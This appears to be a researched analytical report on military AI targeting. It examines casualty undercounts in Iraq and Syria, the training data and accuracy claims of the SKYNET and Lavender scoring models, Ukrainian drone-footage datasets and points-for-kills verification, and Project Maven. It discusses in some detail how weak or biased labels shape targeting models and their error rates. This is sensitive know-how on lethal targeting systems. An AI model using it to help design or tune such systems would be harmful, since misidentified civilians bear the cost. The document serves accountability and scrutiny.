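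One in five of these strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's own data for Iraq. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no ISIS target nearby.

Some of the 103 strikes may have been the work of the Iraqi air force, so the reporters asked US analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's log:

| Strikes included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
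|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |

The rate is still about one in five under the strictest test. The factor of 31 is less certain because it compares three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, where many strikes presumably hit positions far from homes. However, the sample left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the worst losses of the war.

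The comparison also showed that the log was unreliable. The coalition had published a video of its direct hit on a water plant in Qaiyara, but the nearest entry in the log was 600 metres away. When the reporters first asked about the Razzo strike, a press officer said the log contained nothing for that date. More than a year earlier, an internal review had found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition had left the deaths out of its public total, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

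Before the survey came out, the coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, had argued that outside groups exaggerated civilian deaths because they relied on scant and questionable information. That concern is fair for counts made from afar, but it applies much less to people who had examined the wreckage in person. Three weeks after the survey was published, the coalition had not commented publicly on the findings, according to Airwars (2017).

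For her 2021 analysis, Khan and *The New York Times* used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Reviewers judged 216 of the reports "credible", meaning they thought it more likely than not that the strike had killed or injured civilians. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. More than half of the rejected reports were judged noncredible because reviewers found no matching strike in the logs, or too many possible matches.

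She also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. Where outsiders had already investigated on the ground, the military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. In other credible cases, the toll she found was nearly double the official one. Her findings differed most from the military's on how often civilians were mistaken for fighters. Misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases in the military's files but was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents she visited, and that 17 per cent accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her sites were not a random sample, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because a force that still believes it killed fighters has no reason to report a misidentification.

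Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, said that investigators may be unable to reach sites in hostile territory and that the military's figures can change over time. He denied that differences with outside groups reflected a lack of sincerity.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths still differ. For 2020, the Pentagon reported 23 civilian deaths from its operations worldwide, while Airwars estimated at least 102 in four countries, according to Responsible Statecraft. For 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 deaths and 243 injuries, all from three strikes in Yemen in April, according to Singh and Ali (2026). Airwars, which compiles local news, social media posts and official statements for each strike, counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during the same Yemen campaign.

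The Pentagon and Airwars give similar death tolls for some of the strikes in which the Pentagon accepts that civilians died. For an attack on the port of Ras Isa, the Pentagon gives 80 civilian deaths and Airwars at least 84. For a strike on a home in Sanaa, the Pentagon gives five, more than Airwars' initial estimate of three or four (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Most of the gap between their totals therefore comes from incidents for which the Pentagon has accepted no deaths. The gap may narrow, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other reports from Yemen in February 2026.

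The Pentagon's total does not include anyone killed in the boat strikes. Unnamed government officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". The report also corrected the record on 2018 strikes in Iraq and Somalia, acknowledging nine civilian deaths about eight years after they happened.

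## What did SKYNET and Lavender learn from?

Errors in strike records would matter most if targeting software were trained on those records. Little is publicly known about the training data for such software, and most of what is known concerns two scoring models, SKYNET, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Israel's Lavender. No known source shows that either model was trained on the results of strikes. Both seem to have been trained on lists of people whom intelligence officers already suspected, and nobody has publicly explained how those people were chosen.

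The evidence on SKYNET is better than the evidence on Lavender because SKYNET's developers described their tests in slides that later leaked. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military rejects their account.

### Seven couriers

In May 2015 The Intercept (2015) published two presentations on SKYNET that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The more detailed one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), dates from June 2012 and describes an experiment to find couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Couriers were an obvious target because American intelligence had located Osama bin Laden by tracking one through his phone calls.

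SKYNET's developers searched for people who used their phones as couriers did, whether or not those people had ever called a known phone. Analysts often start from a known phone instead and follow its contacts. The developers had metadata on about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used it to calculate 80 features, covering a phone's travel, daily routine and social contacts. For example, couriers travelled more than typical users, so their phones connected to more cell towers. The second presentation lists other signs, such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, visits to airports and a phone that only receives calls.

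The developers received seven training examples of couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity code. The slides don't explain how anyone knew that the users were couriers, or whether the seven pairs belonged to seven different people. For examples of ordinary users, the developers drew 100,000 Pakistani selectors at random and assumed that none was a target. That assumption was reasonable because even if there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, a random 100,000 would contain only about two.

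They then tested whether the model could identify a courier who was not in its training data. They set aside one of the seven couriers, trained the model on the other six and the random phones, and used it to score the one they had left out. They repeated this for each courier.

Their first version averaged the couriers' features and scored each phone by how close it was to that average. It did badly. At a setting that identified half of the held-out couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of everyone else. Guessing at random would have flagged 50 per cent.

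A random forest did much better, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.18 per cent with the miss rate still at 50 per cent. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made an overnight trip last week. A single tree tends to learn chance patterns in its training data. To reduce this problem, a forest trains each tree on a random subset of the data and averages their predictions, as Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* explains.

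Seven couriers are very few to learn from, so the developers searched for more in Anchory, an NSA store of intelligence reports. They extracted mobile numbers from reports with a particular office's code and the word "courier", and kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about eight of the 100,000 random phones.

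The added labels are weak, because a phone number in a report about a courier could belong to his brother or to someone the report's author had ruled out. The travel filter is also a problem, because the developers picked examples for their unusual travel and then trained a model that relies partly on travel. It is unclear from the slides whether those phones were also used as test cases, but if they were, they would have been easy ones. The extra data made the results slightly worse on a separate measure of how near the top of the ranking the known couriers came.

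### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

Both false alarm rates are low, but they would still produce many false alarms because the developers wanted to search all 55 million phones. Nobody knows how many of those phones belonged to couriers, so the table assumes 1,000 couriers, half of whom the model finds.

| Training data | False alarm rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
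| Seven couriers | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Seven couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

Even the better model would therefore be wrong about nine in ten of the people it flagged. If there were only 100 couriers, it would be wrong about 99 in 100. To reach 90 per cent precision with 1,000 couriers, it could flag no more than about one in a million innocent people.

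The miss rate is also much less certain than it looks. If the developers still measured it on seven couriers, "half" means the system missed three or four of them. Detecting four of seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate from about 18 to 90 per cent, even if the seven were a fair sample of all couriers.

The developers ranked the phones by score and looked at the top few hundred, where precision could be much higher. They did not propose treating 99,000 people as couriers. The seven couriers were too few to measure precision in that top group, so the developers used a different test.

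### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The NSA calls a selector "tasked" if the agency has already put it under surveillance. The developers scored all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest-ranked ones were tasked.

| Ranking | Tasked in top 100 | Tasked in top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Forest trained on seven couriers | 1 | 5 |
| Forest trained on seven couriers and numbers from reports | 6 | 21 |

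Six in the top 100 is 46 times the number expected by chance, and the developers took the 21 as a sign that they were "on the right track". But a tasked selector is one that somebody at the agency had already found interesting, for whatever reason. If the random baseline covers all 55 million selectors, about 70,000 of them were tasked, too many for all to have been al-Qaeda couriers. The part of the list that The Intercept could see included people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

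So the test measures how far the model agrees with earlier suspicion, and the result would have been the same if that suspicion had been mistaken. The test also leaves 479 of the top 500 unexplained. They might have been couriers the agency had missed, or traders and lorry drivers who travelled the same roads.

The jump from one to six may also be partly circular. Phone numbers in intelligence reports are the kind an agency puts under surveillance. If the developers did not remove the added numbers before counting, the forest could have ranked them highly simply because it had learned from them. Repeating the test could also be circular. If the agency started monitoring the top 500 after seeing these results, many more tasked selectors would appear near the top of the next model's ranking, even if nobody yet knew whether any of them belonged to a courier.

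The developers called their findings preliminary and wrote that the number of tasked selectors was "hopefully indicative" of good performance outside the laboratory.

One slide shows an example of a match, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group and later sued the US government. His job involved interviewing al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders, and he had met bin Laden several times.

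The slide includes his number in a US database of terrorism suspects, so the government apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. The developers could therefore present the model's selection of him as a success, since the government already considered him a member of al-Qaeda. But the slides contain no evidence for that label, and the NSA declined to explain it. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

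Letters found in bin Laden's compound suggest how the label and the score could both have been wrong. Bin Laden dealt with Zaidan as a journalist, telling his deputies to collect the questions for a documentary. He also worried that the Americans might follow Zaidan to al-Qaeda. The NSA may therefore have had a good reason to watch Zaidan's phone even if he didn't belong to any group. A model that learns from surveillance lists cannot distinguish members from people watched for other reasons unless someone has labelled them separately.

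### What the critics got right

SKYNET drew wide attention in February 2016, when Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on abuses, criticised it in the technology magazine Ars Technica. He called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Ball said that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless.

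The slides support his complaint about numbers. His other point was conditional, but some coverage left out the condition. The developers held out each courier in turn when testing the system, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly described. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) nonetheless reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested the system on new data.

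Ball could still be right about the ordinary phones. The slides don't make clear whether the developers measured false alarms on phones left out of the training data. A forest seldom flags a phone that it was trained to classify as innocent. If the developers used the same 100,000 phones for training and testing, the real false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18 per cent, and 99,000 false flags would be an underestimate.

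The claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people is much weaker. Just Security recounts that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether and how anyone had used its output to choose targets. The design of the experiment suggests surveillance. The team behind it highlighted promising phone numbers that the agency was not yet monitoring, and a courier is most useful to the agency while he is alive and travelling to see his superiors. Popular Science put the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the government was evidently not treating all 99,000 flags as threats.

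SKYNET may still have played a part in drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other Snowden documents show that phone tracking often helped to identify drone targets. A high score could have started an investigation that ended in a strike, but no public document shows that this happened to anyone, and the slides describe the program only as it stood in 2012.

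### A list of "incriminated people"

Lavender is much more clearly connected to killing than SKYNET is, but its output was used for air strikes in general rather than drone strikes in particular. Officers told reporters that strikes on the junior militants it marked typically used unguided bombs, which destroyed whole homes.

The main account of Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine (2024) published that April with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with algorithmic targeting systems during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It scored people from 1 to 100, according to a summary in Fortune (2024).

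Colonel Yoav, who commanded the artificial intelligence centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had already publicly described a similar system at a conference. He said it could locate dangerous people from "a list of previously incriminated people", and that it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that the unit used its AI tools to create 200 new targets during the 2021 fighting in Gaza.

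Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the unit's AI chief and concluded that it described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation described "positive unlabelled learning", in which a developer has a list of known positives, here suspected militants, and a large unlabelled population that contains an unknown number of other militants. The developer has no confirmed civilians to train the model on. SKYNET's developers also lacked confirmed civilians, and they treated the owners of randomly selected phones as innocent.

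One standard version of the method works in two steps. The model first estimates *g*(*x*), the probability that someone with features *x* is on the list. If the list contains a share *c* of all militants, then

probability that the person is a militant = *g*(*x*) / *c*.

Suppose one in 100 people with a certain pattern of calls is on the list. If the list covers half of all militants, the model estimates that two in 100 such people are militants. If it covers a quarter, the estimate is four in 100. So the developer has to guess how many militants are missing from the list before treating the score as the probability that someone is a militant. Abraham says that early in the war the military had no idea who was or wasn't in Hamas, which would have made that guess hard.

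The formula also assumes that everyone on the list is a militant and that the list is a fair sample of all militants. Men who are careless with their phones are easier to catch, so they are probably over-represented on it. It isn't publicly known whether Unit 8200 used this version of the formula, but any version depends on who is on the list.

### Who counted as an operative?

A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included data on civil defence workers, whom the team had loosely classed as Hamas operatives. Civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of rubble, and the law of war protects them as civilians. A source quoted by GZERO Media said other data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff he did not consider militants.

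This is the closest any public account comes to describing wrong labels in a targeting system, but it is one reported recollection and doesn't say how many such people the list contained. A few among thousands might have made little difference, but a few thousand would have taught the model to look for government employees. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that the published accounts don't specify which kinds of data the developers used or how the program reached its conclusions.

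Human Rights Watch also worries about the official definitions. In the West Bank, Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. If the developers used similarly broad definitions for Gaza, the list would be wrong even if the data were entered carefully.

Whom Lavender listed also depended on the threshold that officers set. Four of Abraham's sources said that it listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage, but one said the total kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, he said, Lavender began listing civil defence personnel and police officers.

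His phrase could mean lowering the score threshold or widening the definition. A lower threshold brings in people who resemble the known operatives less closely, so more of them are likely to be mistakes. A wider definition changes whom the model is supposed to flag. If the definition includes anyone who works for the Hamas government, a policeman with a high score is a correct result. He would show up as a false alarm only if somebody checked whether he belonged to an armed group or took a direct part in hostilities, which is the legal test.

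According to the source quoted by Common Dreams, most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had passed his phone to someone else. The original suspicion may have been correct, but a relative or a stranger now had the phone.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The officers said Unit 8200 took a random sample of Lavender's results, cross-checked it and found the program 90 per cent accurate. The military then approved its widespread use. This is the only accuracy figure for Lavender in the published accounts, and its meaning depends heavily on what the unit compared the sample with.

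"Accurate" presumably means that 90 per cent of the people Lavender marked were operatives, a measure called precision. It can hardly mean that Lavender classified 90 per cent of Gaza's population correctly, because with about 30,000 militants among more than two million people, a program that never flagged anyone would be right over 98 per cent of the time.

To measure precision properly, the checkers would have needed evidence independent of Lavender, such as captured membership records, but no public account mentions any. If they checked each person against the same intelligence files the program had used, an informant's lie or an outdated phone record could have caused the same error in both the program's output and the check. If they accepted any link to Hamas as confirmation, they would have counted the civil defence workers as correct identifications. As with SKYNET's tasked selectors,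 a high precision score might mainly show that the model's output matched what the agency already believed.

Outsiders can roughly check the 90 per cent figure against the number of people marked. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put the membership of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 men marked were militants, Lavender would have had to find 33,300 of them, meaning every member of the wing plus 3,300 to 8,300 other militants. This isn't impossible, because Islamic Jihad has its own fighters, but it would be extraordinary for a model to miss nobody. Either the estimates were too low, or precision was below 90 per cent when the list was at its longest, or the list used a broader definition of a militant.

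A changing threshold could explain the difference. In a hypothetical example, officers mark 20,000 people, and a sample shows that 90 per cent of them are militants. They then lower the threshold and mark 17,000 more, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Precision for the whole list is now 76 per cent, but people who remember the original test may still think it is 90. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Unit 8200 repeated its check each time the threshold changed.

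Even if the 10 percent error rate held throughout, 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. One officer who defended using Lavender for junior targets said there wasn't time to investigate every one of them, so you take the margin of error "and live with it".

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

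In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the military calls it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them for unlawful strikes (IDF, 2024). Lavender organises information that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and the military says it regularly updates and verifies the data. Under the intelligence directorate's rules, a person's presence in the database is never enough to make him a target. A trained analyst has to identify him as one, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military says the tools reduce errors by giving analysts more relevant information.

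The statement does not address the 37,000 men or the 90 per cent figure, and it gives no error rate of its own. The denial is also hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk. In its reply to the Guardian, the military denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but Yoav's system located "dangerous people" from a list of suspects, which sounds very much like one. His system may have been something other than Lavender, though the denial covered any such system. The military may also regard a score as a suggestion and not as an identification.

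*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the two sides' accounts differ because officials are describing how the tools should work, while the anonymous officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war, when commanders demanded targets at great speed. That fits the "20 seconds" that one officer reportedly spent on each name. A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed and that scholars should treat such reports with extreme caution.

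His objection has some merit, because nobody outside the military can inspect the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, also concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access. But all six sources were directly involved, and Yoav's public remarks support their account of how the technology works. They are least certain about numbers such as the 90 per cent, which they were passing on from a test that outsiders have never seen.

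The military's and the officers' accounts of what went into Lavender are closer than their dispute suggests. The military says the database rests on intelligence that analysts had already categorised, and the officers say Lavender learned from people whom analysts had already classed as operatives. In both accounts, Lavender starts from earlier human judgements, and an error in those judgements could carry over to other people.

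Later reporting has added little about the training data. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham repeated that Lavender had scored more than two million people and called the threshold arbitrary. The podcast also mentions his report on an internal Israeli database which implied that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy, since it includes bystanders and people killed by ground troops. The *Jerusalem Post* cites a *Washington Post* report that senior Israeli officers debated the quality of the intelligence their systems relied on.

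It is also unclear whether the military ever fed what it learned from its strikes back into the model. Yoav said that his unit updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 fighting, but he did not explain what the updates contained. For the war that began in 2023, RUSI found no sign of a process for correcting the models in use. It cites +972's claim that the military had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. If that is true, the military often had no record of whether it had killed its intended target, let alone whether he had been a militant, and the only label left for him would be the one that had put him on the list.

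## Is footage of past strikes used to train targeting software?

In Ukraine, companies train targeting software on footage of past strikes. The Ministry of Defence lets them train AI models on drone video from the front, including video of attacks on soldiers and vehicles. Far more is publicly known about this data than about the data behind SKYNET or Lavender, partly because Ukraine wants its allies to use it.

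A developer can train a program to detect tanks using footage from the seconds before impact, without any record of whether the strike hit its target. No public document shows that Ukraine or the United States uses recorded strike results as labels for such programs.

### Ukraine opens its archive

On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet launched an experimental project that lets arms manufacturers and foreign partners train models for uncrewed systems on battlefield data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described the data as millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* says the videos include attacks on soldiers and vehicles and moments when a soldier jumps or a driver swerves to avoid a drone. DroneXL,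 a drone news site summarising a *New York Times* report, also lists strike footage among the material.

Companies submit their training code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, and do not get copies of the videos. This protects military secrets but may make it harder for companies to check the labels. The ministry has not explained how much of the footage developers can view.

The platform, Avengers Labs, has a dataset of 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the digital system Ukrainian units use to share video, maps and target reports. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a detection system trained on this dataset finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

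That means a miss rate of 30 per cent. The ministry gives no false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from the announcement.

It is also unclear what the 70 per cent covers. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, applies it only to vehicles and equipment. A person on foot is smaller and easier to hide than a vehicle, so a figure for vehicles may be a poor guide to how well the system detects soldiers.

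Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will make it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. The first technology from the partnership turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source told Janes Britain was also considering using Avengers Labs data for decision support and target identification.

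### Other collections

Ukraine also runs the Brave1 Dataroom, which uses Palantir software and contains visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Russia's Shahed attack drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. They mainly use it to develop interceptor drones. Misidentified civilians are much less of a concern here because a Shahed has nobody on board. However, Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) quotes a plan to extend the Dataroom to other kinds of autonomy.

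Some of the largest collections are outside the ministry. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours by December 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to its library of training data. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train models on it.

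Enabled Intelligence says it has already labelled and validated the footage. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years just to watch it at normal speed, so software probably did much of the labelling, or people labelled only a sample of frames. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reports that Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, did not disclose where the footage came from or which defence customers the company works with. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the footage shows strikes.

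### Who draws the box?

Annotators are people who mark and label the objects in images. The Ukrainian ministry has not said publicly who does this work for Avengers Labs or what rules they follow. *Computer Vision Data Annotator*, a job advertisement on Djinni from an unnamed Ukrainian military start-up, describes in detail how one private company planned to label images for models that fly drones autonomously.

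The company first decides which categories, or classes, an annotator can choose from and writes rules for difficult cases, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees. The annotator draws a box around an object in one frame, assigns a class, and draws the box again some frames later. Software fills in the boxes for the frames between. This saves a great deal of work, but it also copies mistakes. If the annotator labels a civilian as a soldier in a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, the software can repeat the error across all 300 frames.

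To check quality, a second annotator labels some of the same clips, and the company measures whether the two chose the same class and how closely their boxes match. The usual measure is

intersection over union = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

The overlap score is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they don't touch. The company also compares annotators' work with a "gold set" of trusted examples. Later, a trained model proposes labels for new footage and people correct them.

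These checks are good at catching careless work but much weaker against mistakes that all the annotators share. Two annotators who know nothing about a man beyond what the video shows can draw nearly identical boxes around him and both label him a soldier. The military can sometimes supply the missing information. Label Your Data, a commercial annotation company, says its staff worked closely with military personnel when they labelled drone video for an artillery-correction program in 2022 and 2023.

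One developer who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard thought label quality mattered far more than model quality. He told Euromaidan Press that the hard part was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw video (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

### Is there a class for civilians?

The ministry names five kinds of target in the Avengers Labs data: tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. It names no class for civilians, wounded soldiers or people surrendering, but the list may be incomplete, and the full set of classes is not public. Enabled Intelligence describes its labels more broadly, as covering aerial objects, vehicles and "ground activity".

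Developers can train a model to avoid flagging civilians without giving it a "civilian" class. They include footage of civilians and leave them unmarked, so that the model learns to treat them as background. This works only if the data contains enough civilians. If almost everyone in the footage is a soldier, a model can label every person "infantry" and still do well in tests on similar footage. It could then do badly in a town or in another country's war.

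Leaving wounded soldiers unmarked is less likely to work, because a wounded man lying in a field may look almost the same as a healthy one taking cover. Surrender is also hard to recognise from a single frame. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not try to escape, so an annotator may need to watch what that person does next.

The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a clip that would be difficult to label. In April 2026 a Ukrainian attack drone flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and then the video cut out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, showed him lying motionless. He may have been trying to surrender, or he may have been panicking. With only the five published classes, an annotator would have to label him "infantry" in either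 case.

### Points for verified strikes

The brigade that killed him had submitted both videos to claim a reward. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, Ukrainian units earn points for killing or incapacitating soldiers and destroying equipment. They spend the points on drones and other supplies in an online marketplace. About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026, and the scheme had delivered more than 181,000 items since January, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

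Officials change the rewards to influence what units attack. At one point a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The reward for killing a soldier rose from two points to six, and later to 12, as Russia relied more on small groups of infantry. The current values are classified.

Units report their strikes in DELTA and must support each claim with at least two videos. Analysts in Kyiv watch the footage, decide whether the target was "hit" or "destroyed", and award points to the unit. They told the BBC that they review thousands of hits a day (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*). In June 2026 DELTA recorded 200,218 confirmed strikes, almost double the January figure, according to the defence ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). That total includes vehicles, shelters and downed drones as well as people.

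Two videos and an outside reviewer provide better evidence of physical damage than the few seconds of footage used for many American assessments in Iraq and Syria. But the published descriptions cover what was hit, how badly and by whom, and do not mention a separate check on whether a person killed was a civilian, or had been wounded or surrendering before the strike. Analysts may check for this, but the ministry has not published their instructions.

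The points system creates mixed incentives. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked disabled vehicles again for more points. Reconnaissance crews can also earn extra points if someone confirms a hit on a target they found, so both they and the crew that attacks it benefit from a confirmation. But one of the Kyiv analysts said that capturing a Russian soldier was worth ten times as much as killing one. That gives units a strong reason to accept a surrender, and developers could use videos of captures as examples if they wanted to create a "surrendering" class.

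Verified clips could easily end up in the training data, because DELTA stores the strike reports and supplies most of the frames in Avengers Labs. But no public document says that the ministry transfers verified clips from DELTA to Avengers Labs or uses the analysts' decisions as labels. Andreasen argues that a shared battlefield system should record how guidance software performs so that the results can improve the next model, but this is a recommendation to the US Army.

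If the clips entered the training data, their effect would depend on how developers labelled them. An annotator drawing a box around a tank would not need the analyst's decision that the tank was destroyed. But if a developer saved time by labelling every person in a confirmed clip "infantry", the label would rest on the analyst's decision, and a civilian whom a unit had wrongly claimed as a soldier would be used as an example of infantry.

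### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects and people in surveillance footage. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that analysts who stared at screens all day got tired and missed things.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. By December 2017, the military was using the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. US forces had by then carried out covert raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, so the footage could have included strikes. It is not publicly clear whether it did, or whether annotators labelled the people in it simply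 as people or as militants.

Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir took its place. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images for the US government, took over one part. That part, now called Maven, became a program of record in 2023, according to Palantir. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and is about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be.

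The other main part is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data, tracks targets and recommends weapons. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make this a program of record too by the end of September, as DefenseScoop reports in *Feinberg's new Maven directive* (2026). The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability, but a former senior defence official complained of a lack of transparency.

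NGA's Maven depends on commercial labelling. In 2025 the agency gave Enabled Intelligence a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for computer vision. The company also sells the Ukrainian footage, but there is no public evidence that the footage has gone into Maven.

### Whose truck is it?

A vehicle detector can learn what a truck looks like without learning whose truck it is. Suppose that 95 per cent of the objects it labels "truck" really are trucks. If it detects everyone's trucks equally well, then

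share of detections that are enemy trucks = share that are trucks × share of those trucks that belong to the enemy.

The result is about 86 per cent on a military supply road where nine in ten trucks belong to the enemy, but 9.5 per cent on a road to a market where one in ten does. The detector is equally accurate on both roads, and better footage of trucks would hardly help. Information about whose trucks they are has to come from another source, such as an intercepted call or an observer who knows the road.

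A wrong "enemy" label affects an object detector differently from a model that scores people. If a force strikes a farmer's truck and wrongly records him as a fighter, a developer can still use the video to train a detector to recognize trucks, because the label "truck" is correct. A scoring model trained on the farmer's phone records would learn from the wrong "enemy" label.

Classes such as "infantry" or "enemy vehicle" fall between these cases because they combine appearance with a judgement about status or side. A tank is almost certainly military, but both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks. Andreasen describes how DELTA separates detection from classification. The software flags a probable object, and a person then classifies it as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "personnel", and as friendly, enemy or unknown.

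Detectors also make mistakes about appearance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Training on more varied and carefully labelled images might prevent that kind of error, but it would not have helped in a 2019 case in Syria that Shabibi describes, in which Maven correctly detected a vehicle and US forces then attacked it. A survivor says the men inside were farm workers.

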